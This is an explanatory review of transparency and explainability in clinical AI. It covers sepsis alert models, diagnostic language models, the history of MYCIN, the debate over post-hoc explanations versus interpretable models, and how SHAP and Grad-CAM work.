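# Transparency and Explainability of Clinical AI: What Buyers, Clinicians and Patients Are Told, and Whether It Makes Care Safer

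## What it means to understand a clinical AI system

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that takes in data about a patient, such as a scan, a blood result or a typed description of symptoms, and produces an output meant to help with diagnosis or treatment. Most current systems use machine learning. Developers run an algorithm that fits a model to a large number of past cases, so nobody writes down the rules for recognising a disease. The finished model may contain millions of adjusted numbers, and the people who built it may be unable to say why it rated one patient as high risk and another as low risk. How much buyers, clinicians and patients need to understand about a system depends on which system it is and on what "understand" means.

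### Three kinds of system

An image classifier sorts pictures, or regions within them, into categories. Yang (2026) describes one at Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou in *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（上）*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A patient comes in at night with a sudden headache. Five to ten seconds after the CT images reach the server, the software marks a dense area deep in the right side of the brain, labels it a suspected acute haemorrhage and raises a high-risk warning. The doctor on duty looks at that spot first. Hong Guobin, who heads the imaging department, likens the software to a magnifying glass with an alarm and says the doctor still makes the diagnosis.

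A risk score condenses many measurements into one number, and a high enough number sets off an alert. Many of the best-studied examples concern sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER, a neural network used in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Every hour it uses vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and current medicines to calculate a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, a warning appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. If the data differ too much from the training cases, the system returns "indeterminate".

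Large language models generate text, and some now suggest diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE with patients of a Boston primary care practice. Patients answered its typed questions up to five days before an urgent appointment, and AMIE then offered a list of possible diagnoses, which also went to the doctor with the transcript. Among the 98 patients who completed both steps, the list included the eventual diagnosis for 90% and ranked it first for 56%. Such tools have since spread and improved. In October 2026, Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. In November, Mayo Clinic Platform gave clinicians access to a chatbot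 covering more than 35 specialties, according to Vaidya and Hughes (2026) in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*.

Some products combine these designs. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a version of COMPOSER in which a language model reviews borderline scores before any warning reaches a nurse.

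### Transparency, explanation and interpretable models

Transparency is information about a system as a whole: its purpose, the data behind it, its tested performance, its limits, and how its makers update and monitor it. A model card, a short standard document, can supply these facts. An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output for a particular patient. A manager who reads that COMPOSER catches about 80% of sepsis cases has learned about the system, while a nurse who sees that a high lactate level pushed one patient's score over the threshold has an explanation. The nurse can't use the 80% figure to judge that patient, or the lactate value to tell how often the alert is false.

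Official definitions tend to cover the whole system. In *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), Shick, Webber and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) define transparency as how clearly a device's intended use, development and performance are communicated to the people concerned. The definition, quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*, includes the device's logic only "when available". The terms are used more loosely elsewhere. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found transparency, explainability and interpretability used more or less interchangeably.

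An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its actual calculation. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, has sold two versions of a sepsis model that differ in this respect. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes version 1 as a regression with fixed coefficients, which multiplies each input by a set weight and adds the results to get the score. Version 2 adds together the results of many small decision trees. A person could follow any one of these trees but could hardly follow all of them combined.

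Both Epic models are proprietary, and a hospital may use even a simple formula without ever seeing its weights. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) takes up the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, the reader's lack of training, and the complexity of the model. Disclosure can end secrecy but does little to make a complex model easier to understand.

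For complex models, developers usually add a post-hoc explanation, which a second procedure generates after the model has produced its output. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) finds that these methods dominate clinical AI today. The second procedure only approximates the model, as Hildt points out about one popular technique, so its explanation may not match how the model worked. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used, and a doctor can't reliably judge this by how plausible the explanation seems.

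### What an explanation looks like on screen

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that shows how much each part of an image affected a model's output. On a chest X-ray, it might be red over the lower left lung and fade to blue where the pixels made little difference. The map doesn't show what feature the model detected in the red area.

A feature attribution lists each input's share of the predicted risk. Hospital screens often simplify it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the page behind TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. The page lists the measurements in the model with the patient's values and marks the most influential ones with a star, but gives no numbers for how much each counted. In the 62 studies reviewed in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025),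 SHAP, a method for computing such shares, was the most common explanation technique, while heat maps were widespread in radiology and pathology.

An example-based explanation shows other cases alongside the current one. *Proto-Caps* describes a system for assessing lung nodules that shows scores for a nodule's visible attributes, with prototype images of those attributes. In the experiment in *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024), some physicians saw similar images from earlier patients beside the software's advice. (The study calls these "global" explanations, a term that Hildt and others use only for explanations of a whole model.) Another variant shows a changed version of the same case. For example, it might show that the score would have stayed below the threshold if the lactate had been 1.8.

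A written rationale is a prose explanation, typically from a language model. Beside "subarachnoid haemorrhage", it might say that the sudden onset and stiff neck make a bleed more likely than migraine. It appeals to readers because it resembles a colleague's note, but it may not report what led the model to its answer. AMIE, for instance, produced reasoning text and provisional diagnoses between its messages. The researchers could inspect these, while the clinic's doctors received the conversation and a summary.

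### How often an alert is right

Discussions of alerts generally use four measures, and a study of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model gives figures for three of them. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area during which the model ran silently. Of these stays, 1,049 involved sepsis. They counted a score of 25 or more as an alert, which is the starting threshold Epic recommends.

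Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, which was 62% in this study. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, which was 87.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one, because sepsis was rare and even a small error rate among the many patients without it produces many false alerts. For the same model and patients, the value dropped to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, when the researchers judged every score over time instead of one peak score per stay.

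The remaining measure, external validation, tests a system on patients from places or periods that did not supply its training data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of version 2 of Epic's model across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own records. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. A hospital that used another's threshold could therefore miss more cases or get more false alerts than it expected.

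Two more terms describe how users respond to a system's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so a doctor who always agrees with the software or always ignores it is not relying on it appropriately.

### One alert, three decisions

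Suppose a COMPOSER warning appears for a man in the emergency department at San Diego. Several people have had to make decisions about it or soon will.

The purchaser's decisions come months earlier. San Diego's researchers developed COMPOSER, but the health system still had to decide, as any buyer would, whether to switch the alert on, at what score, for whom, and when to retrain or withdraw it. The team chose a threshold that catches 80% of cases. In earlier work, 20.1% of alerts at that threshold were correct. Physicians reviewed the output in a silent trial before launch. The alert goes to nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may be looking after 15 to 20 patients at once. The team checks sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks, and a plan written in advance specifies how large a drop would trigger retraining.

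Buyers therefore need transparency, and figures from patients like the hospital's own. They need to know how many alerts staff will face (in San Diego, 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse) and under what conditions the model was tested. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes how version 1 of Epic's model reportedly picked out high-risk patients 87% of the time, but only 53% of the time on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent predictive ability came from signs in the data of what clinicians already suspected. An explanation of a single alert would probably not have revealed this to a buyer.

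The nurse has only moments to answer the alert. The screen shows that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis, lists the model's "top reasons", and offers three replies: no infection suspected, treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. Nurses chose "will notify" for over half of the alerts. Among patients who did have sepsis, Boussina and colleagues estimate that an 80-year-old man with a typical profile would wait 7.7 hours for antibiotics after "will notify" and 14.5 hours after "no infection suspected". The doctor who gets the message must then decide whether to examine the patient at once, order tests, or start antibiotics and fluids.

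The nurse and doctor both want to know whether this alert is one of the roughly one in five that are right. An explanation seems made to help them judge. If the top reason is a fast heart rate, and the nurse knows that the man is in pain from a broken wrist, the warning is less convincing. Clinicians often ask for this sort of help. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025), a review of studies of health professionals, found that they cared most about the features behind a specific output, followed by its certainty and similar cases.

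Yet when Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months, the clinicians did not think that knowing the logic of an individual alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore it. One emergency physician wanted to know which population the developers had used and whether the validation group "looks like the patients that I'm treating", which is a request for transparency. The study covered one hospital with unusually high uptake, and TREWS there alerted staff only once a sign of organ trouble was present, so they could check the warning at the bedside. The reasons for an alert may matter more when a system warns staff before they can see any sign of trouble.

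The patient usually sees none of this. The ethics board waived informed consent for the San Diego study, and the man in the emergency department may never learn that software prompted the blood test. He still has to decide whether to accept the test and the antibiotics, what to ask, and whether to get a second opinion. To do that, he needs to know what the staff suspect, how sure they are, and what the risks of treatment are. He may also want to know that the suspicion came from a program and that a person checked it. An AMIE patient, by contrast, gave written consent, read the possible diagnoses first-hand, and went to the appointment with them in mind. As a user of the system, that patient needs to know how often the list is wrong.

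### Trust and safety

A clinical AI system makes care safer if it leads to fewer harmful decisions. A missed case of sepsis can kill, and needless antibiotics can also do harm. Researchers often report trust, satisfaction and frequency of use, which are easier to measure, but any of these can rise without a drop in harmful decisions.

An explanation can increase clinicians' trust in an AI system without helping them tell whether its advice is correct. In a vignette study by Prinster and colleagues, which used prepared cases rather than live patients, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, they trusted explanations tied to the image in front of them more than explanations that showed earlier cases, whether or not the advice was correct. *Proto-Caps* reports a small test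 in which six radiologists diagnosed nodules more accurately with the explanations when the model was right, but were more likely to go wrong with them when it was wrong. Explanations that persuade in this way improve care only to the extent that the model is correct.

An accurate tool does not necessarily make care safer. Hildt describes a tool in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and gave no reasons for its alerts. It was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers, but in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those without them. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have contributed, along with false alarms and poor training, but nobody has tested which of these factors mattered.

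In the San Diego study, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital in the five months after launch, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alert. The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, only one of the two sites showed a significant fall, and the researchers did not examine patients treated for sepsis they did not have. Even if the alert saved lives, the study cannot show whether the reasons contributed, because every nurse who got the warning also got the top reasons with it.

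To isolate the effect of understanding, a study must keep the system the same and change only the information people receive. It gives a particular fact or explanation to some buyers, clinicians or patients but not to others, then counts the harmful decisions in each group, including those made when the system is wrong. A harmful decision might be a clinician dismissing an alert or giving an unneeded drug, or a buyer signing a contract for a model that fails on the hospital's own patients.

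## Why understanding is thought to make clinical AI safer, and the case against

### MYCIN and the first demand for reasons

For about fifty years, people have wanted medical software to explain its advice. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which bacterium was causing a serious infection and which antibiotic to give. It used hundreds of if-then rules supplied by experts rather than learned from data. The doctor answered questions about the patient until the program had enough facts to apply the rules.

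Explanation began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN project's own history of this work, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was using, in the programming language LISP. At its weekly meetings, the team saw that showing the same rule in English would help justify MYCIN's question to a doctor. In 1973 Gorry, who had worked on a kidney disease program at MIT, published an essay arguing that experts could use and improve such programs only if the programs gave reasons in terms a physician could understand. Over the next two years, explanation became a major focus at Stanford, and the debugging command became WHY.

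*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts a doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, the program explains that the answer will help to place the organism in a broad family. It has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen. If the patient caught it outside hospital, a rule gives evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Typing WHY again displays the next rule, which uses the family to identify the organism. Another command, HOW, shows where a fact came from. The oxygen result came from another rule. For the gram stain, the program displays "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

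These explanations were faithful because they showed the rule MYCIN was using. They were also shallow, because MYCIN contained no account of why its rules were true and so could not justify a rule that a doctor doubted.

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for an advice program on a scale from −2 to +2. The physicians ranked the ability to explain its decisions first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis 14th, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

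The low score for the item about diagnosis does not mean that these physicians would have given up accuracy to get reasons, because the item required perfection, which doctors don't expect of a colleague either. The sample was also unusual. Of the physicians surveyed, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% who answered a mailing to Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. The survey measured what would make a program acceptable, not whether explanations improved anyone's decisions.

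The MYCIN team gave five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Acceptance and persuasion help patients only when the program is right. Understanding makes care safer only if a clinician, developer, investigator or patient acts differently because of it.

### Clinicians catch errors

A clinician can use an explanation to spot a mistake. For example, if the explanation shows that a sepsis warning was based on a fast heart rate, a nurse can discount the warning because the patient's broken wrist accounts for the heart rate. This works only if the explanation accurately reflects how the model produced the warning and makes the mistake visible. The nurse also needs information that the model lacks, and the time and authority to act on it.

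Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think this is realistic for health records, where each input has a clear meaning. A clinician who sees that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense. In a medical image, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so when a saliency map highlights a kidney, nobody can tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to some irrelevant pattern in the same place.

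*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that post-hoc explanations may not show how a model reached its prediction. They come from a second, simpler model, which can't match the original perfectly because then there would be no difference between the two. The reasons on the screen may therefore have no causal connection with the prediction, yet readers believe they understand it, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". A nurse who dismisses a sepsis warning because the displayed reason looks wrong could be dismissing a good warning if the model really relied on blood pressure. The explanations can also be unstable, with a change of a few pixels producing a very different explanation of almost the same image.

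Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can mislead, but answer that every technology has failure modes and that training can teach people to handle them. They point out that researchers often misuse p-values, yet nobody thinks this is a good reason to abandon significance testing. The comparison is limited because a statistician can check a p-value by recalculating it, whereas Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious ground truth for checking an explanation.

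An experiment can test whether a particular system's explanations help clinicians catch errors. Clinicians judge cases in which the researchers know the AI's advice is wrong, some with the explanation and some without it. The explanation is helping only if it leads them to reject more of the wrong advice.

### Reliance becomes appropriate

Clinicians also need to follow good advice that they would otherwise ignore. The Copenhagen dispatchers, for example, seem to have disregarded many correct alerts about cardiac arrest. Ideally, an explanation will look convincing when the advice is right and odd when it is wrong. If it looks equally convincing in both cases, it just makes clinicians agree more often.

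Accepting more of a system's advice can still raise a doctor's overall accuracy. Suppose the system gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right, and the doctor decides correctly whenever they accept right advice or reject wrong advice. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 70 correct decisions. With persuasive explanations, the doctor accepts 76 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, which makes 78 correct decisions. But the doctor now stops only two of the system's errors instead of ten. If the errors that get through are dangerous, such as missed bleeds, patients may be worse off.

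In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the objection, users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case in front of them, so they rely on intuition. Babic and colleagues add that people build neat stories from partial reasons and become overconfident.

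The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi made a related point. It cites an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when a model displayed its formula than when it displayed nothing. In Ghassemi's view, doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population. A hospital can provide this kind of transparency without explaining any single output.

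Explanations make reliance on AI more appropriate only if they widen the gap between how often clinicians accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. In the example above, explanations narrowed that gap from 25 percentage points to 5.

### Developers and hospitals find faults before harm

Developers can study explanations months before a system reaches a patient, when they have time to examine thousands of cases together and can change the model. The best-known example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk.

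Safety engineers have worked out this use of explanation in the most detail. Before putting a hazardous system into service, companies in many industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents part of a draft safety case for a neural network that uses 25 facts about an intensive care patient to predict whether the patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while leaving it in too long exposes the patient to complications such as pneumonia.

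The main claim in this safety case is that the model predicts readiness at the right time. Narrower claims about the choice of algorithm, the training and the testing support it, and each needs its own evidence. Some of that evidence is ordinary, such as accuracy figures, and the rest comes from explanation methods.

An influence function helped the team choose its training data. The researchers were unsure whether to include patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours of its removal, so they trained one model with these patients and one without. They then picked a patient on whom the models disagreed, and whom the model trained with the failed removals had wrongly rated as ready. The influence function estimates how the error on this test patient would change if a given training case counted slightly more. The estimate is −aᵀH⁻¹b, where a and b are the gradients of the model's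 error on the test patient and on the training case, meaning how fast each error changes as the model's parameters change, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. Three failed removals were among the 15 training cases that did most to worsen the prediction, and the team left such patients out.

Another method tested whether the model relied on clinically sensible information. Feature attribution, averaged over all patients, ranked sedation level first, followed by oxygen concentration and ventilator mode. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Clinicians and published checklists supported this ranking. Finally, the researchers looked for the smallest changes that would reverse a prediction. For a 78-year-old woman whom the model rated as not ready, at least five inputs had to change, which suggests that one faulty reading would not have reversed the prediction.

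The evidence is thin in places. The decision about training data was based largely on a single disputed patient, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient can't establish robustness. An average ranking can also look sensible when a model makes serious mistakes in a small group of patients. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety, and that a model like theirs would often also need clinical trials. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) goes further and proposes making explanation a routine part of the safety process that Britain's National Health Service already applies to health software.

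Critics of explanation largely accept this use of it. Babic and colleagues concede that rough approximations can help researchers form hypotheses about a model and improve it, and Ghassemi recommended explanations for audits in a talk. To measure the benefit, researchers could plant known faults in a set of models and give the models to two teams of auditors, one with explanation tools and one with performance figures broken down by patient group. The tools belong in a safety case if the team using them finds faults that the other team misses.

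### Someone can answer for a mistake

MYCIN's builders thought doctors must understand a recommendation well enough to answer for acting on it, because doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do. The physicians in the 1981 survey also worried about blame. They tended to expect that patients would blame the program for errors in treatment, and they gave their lowest rating to the requirement that a program should become the standard for acceptable practice. Under such a standard, a doctor who overruled the program would have to justify doing so.

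When a model gives wrong advice, the developer may have trained it badly, the hospital may have given it bad data or used it on unsuitable patients, or the clinician may have followed it despite clear evidence against it. A faithful explanation can help investigators find the fault. Suppose a sepsis score stays low and a patient goes untreated. If the explanation shows that the model used a lactate result from the previous week, investigators will look at the hospital's data feed. If every input was correct, they will look at the model. Care becomes safer only if someone then fixes the fault, or if the prospect of blame makes people more careful beforehand.

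Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, make the broadest ethical and legal case for explainability. They examine it from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives and connect it with liability, device approval and informed consent. They conclude that omitting explainability from clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine.

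Babic and colleagues think the supposed link between explainability and accountability may be misleading. They accept that an interpretable model lets investigators retrace a mistake, but a post-hoc explanation only approximates what happened and may mislead them. The problem grows when a product chains several opaque models together, because investigators must combine several partial explanations. Explanations also create a risk for clinicians, because once a screen has shown the reasons, a developer or hospital can say the doctor should have noticed they were poor, even if the doctor had only ten seconds to read them.

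Responsibility may depend more on explanation when a system acts alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When a doctor makes the final decision, the doctor can give reasons for it, though the only reason may be that the software has a good record.

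Researchers could use past incidents to test whether explanations help investigators find the cause of a failure. Investigators would receive records of failures whose causes are already known, including the inputs, the output and the model version, and half the investigators would also receive the explanations. If both groups identify the cause equally often, hospitals need good logs more than explanations.

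### Patients consent or object

Hildt describes the argument from autonomy, which holds that people who don't know how a system reached its output can't weigh the reasons for it and can only choose whether to rely on it. With an explanation, a patient might notice that the record lists a disease they never had, or that a recommendation is based on the assumption that they want to live as long as possible, when they care more about staying at home.

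For this to make care safer, someone must tell the patient, the patient must understand, and another course of action must be available. The advice that patients object to must also be bad. A patient who refuses a correct recommendation because the explanation sounded strange has exercised a right but may be harmed as a result.

Babic and colleagues separate safety from fairness. For ordinary diagnosis, they would put accuracy first. But if a model's estimates of kidney damage are used to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it is somewhat less accurate, because people have a claim to know in advance how a scarce resource will be shared out. They also suggest letting people change a model's inputs to see how its results change. Parents facing an extremely premature birth, for example, can use a decision aid with a doctor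 to see how different uncertainties alter the risks and benefits of resuscitation, without learning how the calculation works.

Whatever consent law requires, evidence that explanations to patients make care safer would have to come from patients' decisions, not from higher scores for feeling informed. Patients who receive explanations would have to correct more errors in their records, or turn down more treatment that conflicts with their stated priorities, without refusing more treatment that they need.

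### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London questions whether medicine should give explanation such a high priority. Engineers can explain why a bridge stands because they know nearly all the causes that matter, but medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. A convincing theory can even do harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London therefore argues that hospitals should test AI systems rigorously and use them only for the tasks on which they have done well. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" because it would lead to missed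 diagnoses.

Ghassemi and colleagues also put validation first, including external validation, and warn against making explanation a condition of clinical use. Babic and colleagues want regulators to assess how a device performs in the hands of its intended users, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They compare medical AI to prescription drugs, which many doctors trust because regulators and other experts have examined them, even though the doctors know little about the trials behind them.

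Cinà and colleagues answer that a hospital can insist on thorough testing and still ask for explanations. They add that trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients, so it makes sense to use explanations to rule out implausible models before a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs, pointing out that only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because its users must understand it well enough to control the ways it can fail.

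The comparison with drugs is also weak because a risk score depends on local patients and records, whereas a lithium tablet is chemically the same in every hospital. This is why Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health systems. A hospital can therefore infer less from a good trial of a model elsewhere than from a good trial of a drug. That weakens the case for relying on one round of validation, but it supports local testing and monitoring rather than explanations of single outputs.

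### Averages and single patients

Defenders of explanation can also point out that validation measures how a model performs across groups of patients, while the individual being treated may have a rare condition or a recent operation that the model ignores. Cinà and colleagues suggest that clinicians treat an explanation like one more test result, to be weighed against the scan, the blood results and the examination.

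Average accuracy does not establish whether an alert is correct for a particular patient, and an explanation may not either. A nurse who learns that a fast heart rate raised the risk score still does not know whether the alert is correct. To help, the explanation has to be faithful for that patient, and Ghassemi and colleagues find current methods weakest for individual patients. Alternatively, a hospital can report how often the system is right for narrower groups, such as patients over 80 or after surgery, and a system can withhold its score when a patient looks unlike its training cases, as COMPOSER does. Neither method will cover every unusual patient, so a clinician's own knowledge still matters. An experiment could measure whether an explanation helps clinicians use that knowledge better than a subgroup figure would.

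### Using a model that people can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees with the critics that post-hoc explanations are dangerous, but concludes that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. An interpretable model's explanation is the calculation itself, as it was with MYCIN's rules. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Under this rule, hospitals would rarely be able to use a black box for such decisions.

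Much of this dispute is about whether interpretable models are less accurate. If an interpretable model performs as well as an opaque one, London's charge of lethal prejudice does not apply, and Jia and colleagues say developers should prefer the interpretable model. Cinà and colleagues cite an interpretable stroke model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods. Babic and colleagues accept that simple models can compete when the data are a few well-defined facts from a patient's record, but expect them to be less accurate with images and genetic sequences.

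The ventilator study shows that using ordinary clinical measurements does not guarantee that a simple model will perform as well as a complex one. Its neural network scored 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. This looks like a real loss of performance for the simple models, but the comparison used one dataset and standard versions of those models. Rudin's rule would require a much more thorough search for a good interpretable model.

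Two philosophical papers argue for comparing models on more than test-set accuracy. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote argues that opacity matters because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients and that clinicians and machines make good decisions together. He considers interpretable models the most promising remedy. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, whose extra accuracy doesn't help patients if clinicians ignore it.

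A busy clinician still has to read an interpretable model. Jia and colleagues note that even a simple type of model is hard to follow when it has too many inputs, and in the experiment that Ghassemi cited, people failed to correct the model whose formula they could see. Replacing the black box therefore solves the problem of faithfulness but leaves open whether clinicians will catch more errors. To find out, a hospital could test the best interpretable model and the best black box on the same new patients, with clinicians using each, and count the harmful decisions that remain.

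## Technical tests of whether explanations match the model

Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model doesn't require clinicians or patients. Developers can change the model, the patient's data or the text of the explanation, and check whether the output and the explanation change together.

### Dividing a risk score among its inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a feature attribution method. SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. It divides among the model's inputs the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction.

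Suppose a sepsis model has only two inputs, lactate and age. It predicts a risk of 10% with neither, 18% with lactate alone, 12% with age alone and 30% with both. Lactate's share of the 20-point rise depends on which input is added first. Adding lactate first raises the predicted risk from 10% to 18%, or 8 points, while adding it after age raises the predicted risk from 12% to 30%, or 18 points. Lactate's Shapley value is the average of the two, 13 points. Age adds 2 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 7 points, and the two values add up to the full 20-point rise.

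With more inputs, the calculation takes every possible set S of the other inputs, measures how much the prediction v changes when input i joins them, and averages the results:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the first bracket is the share of all orders in which the inputs before i are exactly those in S. The ventilator model in the safety case by Jia and colleagues has 25 inputs, which can form more than 33 million sets, so software usually estimates the answer.

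*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that no other method of attribution satisfies the same four conditions. The two that matter most to a clinician are that the shares add up to the full difference between the prediction and the average, and that an input that never changes the prediction gets a share of zero.

The shares can still mislead because they hide how inputs interact. In the example, lactate alone adds 8 points, age alone adds 2, and another 10 appear only when the model has both. The Shapley calculation splits those 10 points evenly, so a nurse who reads "lactate 13, age 7" can't see that this patient's lactate counts for much more in combination with their age.

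The result also depends on how the software treats an input as unknown. A trained model needs a value for every input, so when the software leaves out a patient's age, it must substitute another value. It can use ages from randomly chosen patients, which may create combinations that no real patient has. Or it can use ages only from patients with similar lactate, but then an input the model ignores may receive a share because it is correlated with one the model uses. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) finds that faithfulness varies significantly with this choice, and that some versions can contradict what experts know.

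Whichever version the software uses, the numbers describe the model, not the illness. Lactate often rises because sepsis is already harming the body, so a share of 13 points doesn't mean that lactate made the patient ill, or that lowering it would cut the risk by 13 points. Some clinical researchers now attach this warning to their own charts, as *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* does for sepsis. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, adds that the high importance of embryo quality is no evidence that improving it would change a patient's chance of a live birth.

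### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) devised one of the most widely used ways to make a saliency map in *Grad-CAM*. It works on convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer produces a set of grids, called feature maps, and each grid records how strongly a particular pattern appears at each position. The grids in the last of these layers are small, often 14 by 14 cells, and record complex patterns, such as part of an object.

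Let y be the network's score for pneumonia and Aₖ one of the feature maps. Grad-CAM first works out how much y would change if each cell of Aₖ increased slightly. It averages these values over all Z cells, which gives the feature map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero, a step that engineers call ReLU:

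L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Finally, the software stretches the grid L over the original image and colours it. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because those areas probably count towards other categories. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

The result is coarse because, on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers a square 16 pixels wide. Grad-CAM also gives each feature map one average weight, even if a pattern counts for more in one part of the lung than in another.

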